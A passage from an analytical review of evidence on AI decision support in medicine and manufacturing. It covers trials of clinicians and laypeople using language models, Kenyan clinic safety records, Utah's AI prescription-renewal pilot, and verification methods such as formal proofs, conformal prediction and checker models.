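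Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to judge the written plans of 59 patients, selected mainly because the on-site physicians saw large potential harms or large changes. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. By the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients, the share fell by under 4 points, which could be due to chance. The two groups differed largely over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academics may have been right to value that care for its long-term benefits, or the on-site physicians may have known that it would not help with the problem that brought the patient in. Either way, a study that relied on reviewers of written records would have found a clear benefit.

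The health workers did not filter the advice well. On average, the model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Of the suggestions the health workers followed, 58% brought the plan closer and 35% moved it further away, so they chose only slightly better than chance. Some of the bad advice came from gaps in their notes. But when the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead, it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

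### Members of the public

People without medical training have even more trouble using a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what the condition might be and what they should do about it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that did not use these models.

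The models alone identified 94.9% of conditions, but people using them identified under 34.5%. The comparison group tests whether this gap arose only because the scenarios were hard for laypeople. Bean and colleagues conclude that people do better with online searches or their own judgment than with the models.

The models were given the whole scenario when they worked alone, but users had to choose which details to mention. Nature Asia reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. A model that asked better questions might therefore help users more than one with greater medical knowledge. All three models are old by late-2026 standards. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people worried about their own symptoms might describe them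 more fully.

### Useful advice that doctors leave out

Doctors can at least judge which details matter, and a trial with a newer model found that AI did help them. In April 2026, as part of the NOHARM project, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians in the United States six written cases each. Every physician did two cases with ordinary reference sources and no AI, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. This crossover design compares each physician with themselves, so differences in skill between physicians matter much less.

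Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone, partly because they made little use of the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 physicians exchanged any messages with it, and they sent an average of 1.8 per case. Physicians often left appropriate recommendations from these conversations out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to what they wrote themselves, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did.

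NOHARM's strict scoring also penalises doctors for leaving out the obvious, so this does not mean they should copy out everything a model suggests. Wu and colleagues found a larger gap between physicians who chose to use AI and those who did not, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the assigned conditions because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Wrong advice that doctors follow

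A doctor's check on a model, like one model's check on another, is less useful when both tend to be wrong in the same cases. Even if their errors would have been independent, a doctor who sees the model's answer may adopt its mistakes. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

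Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss occurred in the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that bad advice does damage, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better with no advice. The errors also appeared in half of the cases, which would be an unusually high error rate for a model.

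Warnings can reduce the harm from incorrect AI recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. A random half also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

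The benefit may be smaller in practice. Researchers had inserted these errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models are more likely to make it too, so the light may show green.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians handled mistakes that an AI system made on its own in a study of skin conditions. The system, CORA, searches medical texts and cites passages to support its answers. The physicians used a version that ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open model. The study was not randomised. All 46 physicians answered each multiple-choice question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

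Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the question, since no group did that without CORA. The table shows how often physicians changed their minds when they disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right.

| What happened | Physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
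|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The second row shows false reliance, which means following a system's wrong advice. Developers add citations so that doctors can check an answer, but a passage about the right disease can look like support for a wrong conclusion. The figures are based on only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded might have been more likely to think the citations supported it. An experiment that randomly varied the quality of the citations could test whether the citations themselves contributed to false reliance.

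Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's. This preserves evidence of what the clinician thought and keeps the model from copying it. They cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. Recording a judgment first does not fully protect the clinician's final decision. The physicians in the CORA study had all committed to an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

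### Whether named concepts help people catch errors

Concept-based systems give people something more specific to check than a citation. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps, using two randomised studies with 705 people recruited online. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished between two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". Neither task was medical or industrial.

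Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that the user could correct | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts added little to their overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI support. The concepts helped with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer classified 55% of these correctly, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts. This 13-point gain adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy because the model was wrong on only two emails in ten. The gain was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the bird study found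 no significant difference of this kind.

Being able to correct the concepts helped only some users. In the bird study, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, so they mostly corrected real mistakes. They were right on 88% of the items where they made a change and 79% of the others. In the email study, where it is less clear whether a concept is present, making a change did not improve accuracy. In each study, about a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Those who did may simply have been more attentive, which could explain the higher accuracy on the birds, although the same self-selection produced no comparable gain on the emails.

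Radiologists know far more about lesions than these participants knew about sparrows, so they might spot a wrong concept more often or pay less attention to the display. Bogani and colleagues mention an earlier study with dermatology experts, but it could not isolate the effect of the concepts because no group saw the model's answer without them.

In a related experiment in 2024, Senoner and colleagues compared factory workers who inspected products with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas of the image and workers whose system gave only its assessment. Highlighting shows an inspector where to look but does not name the fault, so the experiment did not test whether concepts such as "crack" or "lack of fusion" help. A factory could test this faster than a hospital could. Researchers could mix parts with known defects into the normal flow, randomly assign inspectors to see the system's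 verdict with or without its concepts, and count how many defective parts each group lets through.

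## What records of systems in use show

A trial usually tests one version of a system for a few months. Records of everyday use can cover many more cases, including kinds that no researcher would have thought to test. But people choose when to use the system, and the records contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The randomised trial in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics found no clear effect on treatment failure. The same research group also examined how clinicians there had used an earlier version of AI Consult, in which they clicked a button to send their notes to GPT-4o. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians did so in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of Kenyan doctors then reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits,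 comparing the clinician's first notes, GPT-4o's advice and the final notes.

The panel judged that 99% of the answers agreed wholly or mostly with local guidelines. It also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8%), with major safety concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78. Only 14 answers departed from the guidelines, so a clinic that monitored only agreement with guidelines would have missed at least 101 of the 115 harmful answers. Sivanathan and colleagues cite the study as an example of high average performance obscuring harm.

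The harmful answers most often recommended an unsuitable medicine (54 visits) or left out an important possible diagnosis (37 visits). The panel also found invented or inaccurate content in 50 answers. GPT-4o read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

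The clinicians' own first notes raised safety concerns more often, in 547 visits (37%). In 137 of those, the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. Changes prompted by GPT-4o fully or partly removed a risk in 118 visits.

Harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67 of 115 visits (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Sivanathan's group give 59% because they add two rounded percentages. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, so they seem to have preferred the harmful advice.

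Part of this difference probably comes from how the study counted. The researchers re-examined the major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas acting on beneficial advice meant changing the notes. Clinicians made no changes in 62% of visits. The severity ratings are also uncertain, because one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

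Follow-up reviews of the 67 cases found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice, but by the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 4.5%. If the sample represents all 36,670 uses, clinicians adopted harmful advice in about 1,700 visits over the three months, and up to about 75 patients could have been harmed. The researchers also worked from clinic records without contacting patients, so they could have missed someone who got worse and went to a hospital elsewhere.

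### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Kenya, a clinician always decided what to do with the advice. Utah is testing whether an AI system can eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. In January 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) agreed to waive some of the state's rules for Doctronic, a health technology company, but said this was not an endorsement. The pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

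Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a system that renews prescriptions. A patient chooses a medicine, answers a few questions and pays $4. The system can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start or change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of review by doctors. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors check renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. Nonalgorithmic reports that the first phase covers 250 requests in each group of medicines and the second covers the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says instead that Doctronic will check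 10% of cases in the second phase.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This answers the objection only for the first phase.

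Much depends on the patient information available to the system. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared pharmacy dispensing records with full medical records. Dispensing records show which medicines a patient has collected, but they don't reliably include blood tests, blood pressure readings or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The office accepts that such information matters most in long-term conditions, the kind the pilot covers.

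The office nevertheless decided against requiring full records. It pointed out that doctors often approve queues of refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already dispense some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that the company record patients' reasons for declining.

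The memorandum argued, among other things, that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposed requiring recent test results for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Evidently, the list still included some drugs for which the missing information mattered.

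### Agreement of 91% or 97%

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new blood tests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

When the AI recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare explains that the 97% figure counts every case in which either doctor considered the renewal appropriate. Converting the percentages to 1,000 requests gives these numbers:

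| AI's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor considered this overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is the more flattering one because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse. Suppose second doctors had reviewed every recommended renewal and had agreed with 91% of them too. Both doctors would then have agreed in

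91% + 91% − 97% = 85%

of cases. Some disagreement is normal, however. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, says that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

None of these percentages measures how often the AI was right. Doctronic's own doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys are failing but the blood test that would show it is missing, the AI and both doctors can approve a dangerous renewal. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, make the same point that the system's safeguard rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

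### What a record without serious incidents can show

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside security test found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

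Nonalgorithmic relays figures that journalists obtained from the state, which show 2,317 refill requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic says that no adverse events occurred. Even if that is correct, by the rule of three, 600 renewals with no adverse events are compatible with serious harm in up to one renewal in 200. The requests that the AI did not complete provide no evidence about the safety of those it did.

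The evidence for any one drug is much weaker. If the 600 renewals were spread evenly over about 190 drugs, each drug would have about three, so a danger specific to one drug could easily go unseen. The planned phases would help somewhat. If a group of medicines had no serious errors in its first 250 requests, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. After another 1,000 requests without one, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 400.

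The clean record in the first phase is partly due to the doctors who reviewed the renewals. Thirteen renewals flagged for safety concerns are better evidence about the AI itself, because both reviewing doctors disagreed with it. If these were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, they make up at least about 2.2% of that total. With exactly 600 renewals, the 95% interval would be 1.2% to 3.7%. Many of the 13 might have done no harm, but in the third phase most such renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them.

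Unreported harm widens the uncertainty further. A patient who falls may not suspect a blood pressure pill, and the hospital may not know that an AI system renewed the prescription. If people reported only one serious harm in ten, a lack of reports from 600 renewals would be compatible with a rate as high as

3 / (600 × 0.1) = 5%.

Harms may also be difficult to trace. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who say the state's agreement frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request.

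Random checks don't depend on anyone complaining, but they can miss rare errors. Suppose the system makes a serious error in one renewal in 1,000 and doctors check 10% of its decisions. Over 10,000 renewals, it would make about ten serious errors. The doctors would find one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. The checks also need to be independent of the company. Stanford Law School noted in March that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation, but the state has since started one with ten volunteer clinicians.

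### No comparison group

An accurate error rate alone would not show whether Utah should continue the pilot, because ordinary renewals go wrong too. The May memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If easier renewals kept more people on their medicines, the service could save lives despite occasional errors.

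A quick prescription renewal may help a patient who would otherwise have run out of medicine, but a patient who would otherwise have seen a doctor loses a check-up. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' medical history or circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. The pilot's records don't show what each patient would have done without the service. The state could find out more by offering it to a random half of applicants and following both halves through pharmacy and hospital records.

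The Kenyan records have the same weakness. Clinicians may have clicked the button more often for difficult patients, which would make the tool look worse than it was in a simple comparison with other visits. The notes also do not show what a clinician planned to write before reading the advice, so GPT-4o may get credit for some changes the clinician would have made anyway.

### Changing software

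Records accumulate slowly, and the system may change before there are enough. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests in cases where doctors considered it overcautious. In the table above, this would ideally turn the 87 overcautious referrals into renewals and keep the 193 justified ones as referrals. If the change also caused the system to approve a tenth of the justified referrals, it would add about 19 unsuitable renewals to the 22 that neither doctor approved. Results from before the change could not show whether this had happened.

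The company also hopes to add drugs, possibly including some injectable ones, which it left off the first list for safety reasons. Experience with blood pressure tablets would be weak evidence about those.

AI Consult also changed, and the randomised trial tested a later, automatic version, so the 7.8% rate of harmful advice from 2024 does not apply to it. Agweyu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring after release, as for new drugs, partly because companies often update their models. Such monitoring is much more useful if each record includes the version of the model, its instructions and the list of permitted drugs, because good results from an old version can otherwise hide poor results from a newer one.

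### Factory records

Factories rarely publish comparable records of errors by their AI systems, so there is little public evidence about how often these systems fail in production. A factory's own records can also undercount the defects its systems miss. When a weld-inspection program rejects a sound weld, the inspector who rechecks it will discover the false alarm, but a cracked weld that the program passes is recorded only if it fails or someone happens to look again. Most of the program's recorded errors can therefore be false alarms even if it misses many cracks.

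The factory can correct this by reinspecting a random sample of the welds that passed. If it reinspects 300 and finds no cracks, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed welds are cracked, provided the reinspection is reliable. At the prices Di Francesco and colleagues assumed, inspecting 300 sound welds by hand costs £105,000, about as much as leaving two cracks in service. In a batch of 10,000 passed welds, a 1% rate would mean 100 cracks and an expected cost of £4.9 million.

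## Proofs, statistical guarantees and automatic checks

Reinspecting parts by hand is expensive, and it finds errors only after the system has made them. Automatic checks can examine every answer before anyone uses it, but each kind depends on an assumption that someone has to establish in another way.

| Technique | What it can establish | What it assumes | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
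| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case | The statement and the description of the system are right | False findings, faulty sensors, a badly chosen requirement |
| Conformal prediction | A list of answers contains the right one at a chosen rate | New cases resemble the calibration cases | Frequent errors in a small group |
| A second model, or abstention | Fewer errors on test questions, with no guarantee | The checker does not share the error, or the model can tell when it is unsure | Confident errors |
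| Limits on what the model decides | The output agrees with facts computed elsewhere | Those facts are right | Errors in the classifier or simulation |

### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by a fixed rule from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. The author has to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean relies on a small trusted core, and separate programs can recheck the proofs it accepts (de Moura, 2026, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*). The check is therefore equally reliable whether the proof comes from a careful mathematician or a language model that often makes mistakes.

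Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but to trust the result, a mathematician only has to confirm that the final statement and its definitions correctly express Fermat's theorem.

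For software, the right statement to prove is often harder to write. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the example of zlib, a compression program that an AI model translated into Lean and proved correct. The theorem states that compressing any file smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller.

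Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers already test these libraries by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of the programs used for these tests end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

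These proofs avoid the test-size limit described by the rule of three, because they cover every permitted input instead of a sample. They assume that the real computer behaves like their mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They also don't rule out wrong answers that cause no crash. A program that confused milligrams with micrograms when calculating a drug dose could still have a valid proof of this kind.

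### Checking that a diagnosis follows from the findings

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, apply formal logic to chest x-ray reports. They first published the method in February 2026. A report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. The check has four steps:

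1. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes both sections.
2. A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, turns the findings into a list of yes-or-no statements. It marks anything the report does not mention as absent.
3. The system adds rules that link findings to diagnoses. GPT-5.2 drafted these rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians corrected them.
4. A solver called Z3 tests whether the findings and rules could all be true while the diagnosis was false. If they could not, the diagnosis follows from the findings.

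Suppose the findings include a blunted costophrenic angle, the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and a rule states that blunting there means a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Assuming no effusion contradicts the rule, so the diagnosis follows. If the impression leaves it out, the system reports a missed diagnosis. If the impression adds pneumonia without a supporting finding, the solver can find a consistent case without pneumonia, so the system marks the pneumonia diagnosis as unsupported.

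Singh and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Stated diagnoses that followed from its findings | Diagnoses implied by its findings that it stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94% | 43% |
| MedGemma-27B | 79% | 71% |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 47% | 20% |

Qwen rarely stated an unsupported diagnosis but left out more than half of those its own findings implied. The paper also reports a "soundness" of 96% to 99% for the seven models and defines it as the share in the table's first column of figures. These values are higher than the table's and fit the other published figures only if they also count each diagnosis that a report rightly left out, so the table's lower percentages are more informative.

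The researchers then used the solver as a filter, deleting every unsupported diagnosis from reports on two sets of images with known diagnoses, NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate for every model, but the filter also deleted correct ones. For MedGemma-27B, the published rates imply that it removed 56% of the false diagnoses and 9% of the true ones on NIH-CXR14. On CheXpert, it removed 43% of the false ones and 42% of the true ones, which is little better than deleting diagnoses at random.

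The solver rejects a true diagnosis when the model omits the finding that supports it, and accepts a false diagnosis that follows from a false finding. For example, if the model reports a blunted angle that is not in the image, the solver will confirm the effusion. Singh and colleagues accept this limit and leave it to radiologists to check the findings against the image. The translation into logic can also contain errors. Experts checked 100 translations and found none, which by the rule of three is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

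### Control code for machines

Formal checking suits factory controllers because their programs are often small and their safety requirements are short. For example, a press may have a ram that must never move while the guard is open. Suppose an AI model writes code for it with two rules: switch the motor on if the operator presses "start" and the guard is closed, and switch it off when the ram reaches the bottom.

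A model checker is a program that explores every state a controller can reach. Here it would find that the motor stays on if the operator closes the guard, presses "start" and opens the guard while the ram is still moving down. A tester who always kept the guard closed would never see this dangerous fault. Adding a rule that switches the motor off whenever the guard opens removes it, and the checker can then confirm that no sequence of inputs leaves the motor running with the guard open. A controller with 20 on-off signals has about a million signal combinations, which a computer can search quickly.

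The proof assumes that the sensor reports the guard's position correctly. It also covers only the motor, and a heavy ram may keep moving briefly after the motor stops. An engineer has to measure that delay and include it in the requirement.

Published checks on AI-written machine code are often weaker than this. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that general language models can write G-code with valid syntax, but people often have to correct it, especially for complicated shapes or unusual machines. Some specialised systems check the syntax and geometry and have the model fix any errors. These checks can catch a malformed command or a path that cuts the wrong shape, but most of these systems don't check the program against a physical simulation of the machine.

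### Conformal prediction

For many medical and factory questions, no rule determines the answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, offers a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. It replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers and controls how often the list contains the right one. It works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability.

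Suppose a hospital wants lists of possible diagnoses that leave out the right one no more than 10% of the time. It has records of 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, and the developers used none of these records in training.

1. For each of these patients, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n patients and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
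3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient a 55% probability of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure, 10% of a blood clot in the lung and 5% of other causes, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

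The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It falls at or below the threshold in 90 of those places, so the list has at least a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists, and a list of eight diagnoses may be of little use to a doctor.

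The 90% is also an average over all the groups of 99 patients the hospital might have collected. For one particular group, the long-run rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%. With 999 patients, it will usually be between about 88% and 92%.

### Good coverage on average, poor coverage where it matters

The lists can contain the right diagnosis for exactly 90% of patients and still miss it for every patient with a rare disease. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 900 of the other 980 but for none of the 20, the overall rate is still 90%. The calibration cases do little to prevent this. About two of the 99 would have the rare disease, and if the model gave it a low probability, their scores would be among the nine above the threshold, where they have no effect on its value.

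A different problem arises if a factory starts welding a new alloy after calibration. The new welds come from a different population than the old ones, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The system will still produce lists of possible defects that look the same as before. The plant can recalibrate on welds in the new alloy, but it first needs to know their true condition, which may require cutting them open.

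A developer can calibrate separately for each disease or alloy, which gives a guarantee for each one, but this again requires enough cases of each. A useful threshold needs at least 9 cases for a 90% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, a hospital would have to go through about 99,000 patients to find the 99 cases needed for a 99% guarantee.

Like average accuracy, the method does not account for how serious each error is, so a list that leaves out a heart attack counts the same as one that leaves out indigestion. It also requires a way to score possible answers, so it is hard to apply to a language model that writes a page of free-form advice.

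### A second model as checker

Another language model can check free-form advice, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. One remedy is to give the checker access to outside evidence. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) describes such a checker, called Med-TIV. It reads a question and another model's reasoning, searches medical abstracts and textbooks as often as needed, and labels the reasoning right or wrong.

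The researchers trained Med-TIV, which is based on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, by rewarding it for correct verdicts. To test it, they had a model answer each question up to 32 times, used Med-TIV to remove the answers whose reasoning it judged wrong, and took a vote among the rest. The table shows the accuracy on MedQA, a set of American licensing-exam questions.

| Model answering | Single answer | Plain vote | Vote after Med-TIV's check |
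|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 23.5% is relative to the weakest model's score when it gives a single answer. The absolute gain is 14.3 percentage points, of which 5.4 come from plain voting alone. For the strongest model in the table, the checker added only 0.7 points to plain voting. With the checker, all three models scored close to 76%, perhaps because the checker's own ability sets the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 90.3% without a checker, so Med-TIV would probably do little for the models of late 2026.

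In a separate comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, a checker trained without search raised accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%, so most of the benefit came from training the checker to judge reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the documents it searches may not cover recent findings, rare diseases or regional guidelines, so evidence may be missing when a doctor most needs it.

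### Letting the model answer "unknown"

A model can also check itself by declining to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. In August 2026, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 in *Rethinking LLM Verification*. They asked the models to label each option in four-option exam questions separately as true, false or unknown.

For every 1,000 options in the MedReason set, GPT-5.5 was right about 878 times, answered "unknown" 21 times and was wrong about 101 times. DeepSeek-R1 answered "unknown" only 3 times and was wrong about 154 times. Labelling every option false would give 750 right answers, since only one option in four is correct. A hospital that sent only GPT-5.5's unknowns to a doctor would miss about five wrong answers for each option it sent.

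Abstention still carried some information, because the models reported lower confidence when they abstained. Ranjan and colleagues used it to decide when to look something up:

1. The model writes out its reasoning about all four options without choosing one.
2. It labels each option using only that reasoning.
3. If it labels any option unknown, the system retrieves definitions for that option from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms.
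4. The model then reassesses all four options.

With GPT-5.5 on MedReason, the second pass raised the share of questions answered correctly from 82.9% to 92.5% and the share of options labelled correctly from 92.0% to 96.2%. When the model reassessed 100 questions without definitions, the share of options labelled correctly rose by only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the definitions mattered.

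But the published counts suggest that abstention does not explain the whole gain. GPT-5.5 labelled 95 options unknown, and the second pass fixed 64 of them. At most 95 questions should therefore have had a second pass, yet the number answered correctly rose by about 96. The second pass apparently also changed answers to some questions on which the model had not abstained. Its instructions also added a direction to compare the options and the information that exactly one was correct, which a doctor with a real patient would not have.

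After the second pass, GPT-5.5 labelled only 0.5% of options unknown and was confidently wrong on about 3.4%. Ranjan's group warn against relying too heavily on abstention as a safety signal in clinics. An "unknown" label is a good reason to look for more evidence, but an answer without one still needs checking.

### Fixing the facts before the model writes

A developer can also limit what the language model can get wrong. Requiring CAD agents to measure their parts before declaring them finished greatly reduced silent failures. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and compute every fact and the recommended action before the language model writes anything.

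One system measures vibration on a milling machine, and a neural network classifies the tool's wear as incipient, normal or severe. A second classifier of a different type also estimates the wear. If the two disagree, or the first classifier's confidence is below 85%, a fixed rule sets the action to "review now". Otherwise, the action is "replace" for severe wear and "continue" for incipient or normal wear. A language model turns these results into a report for the machine operator but cannot change the action.

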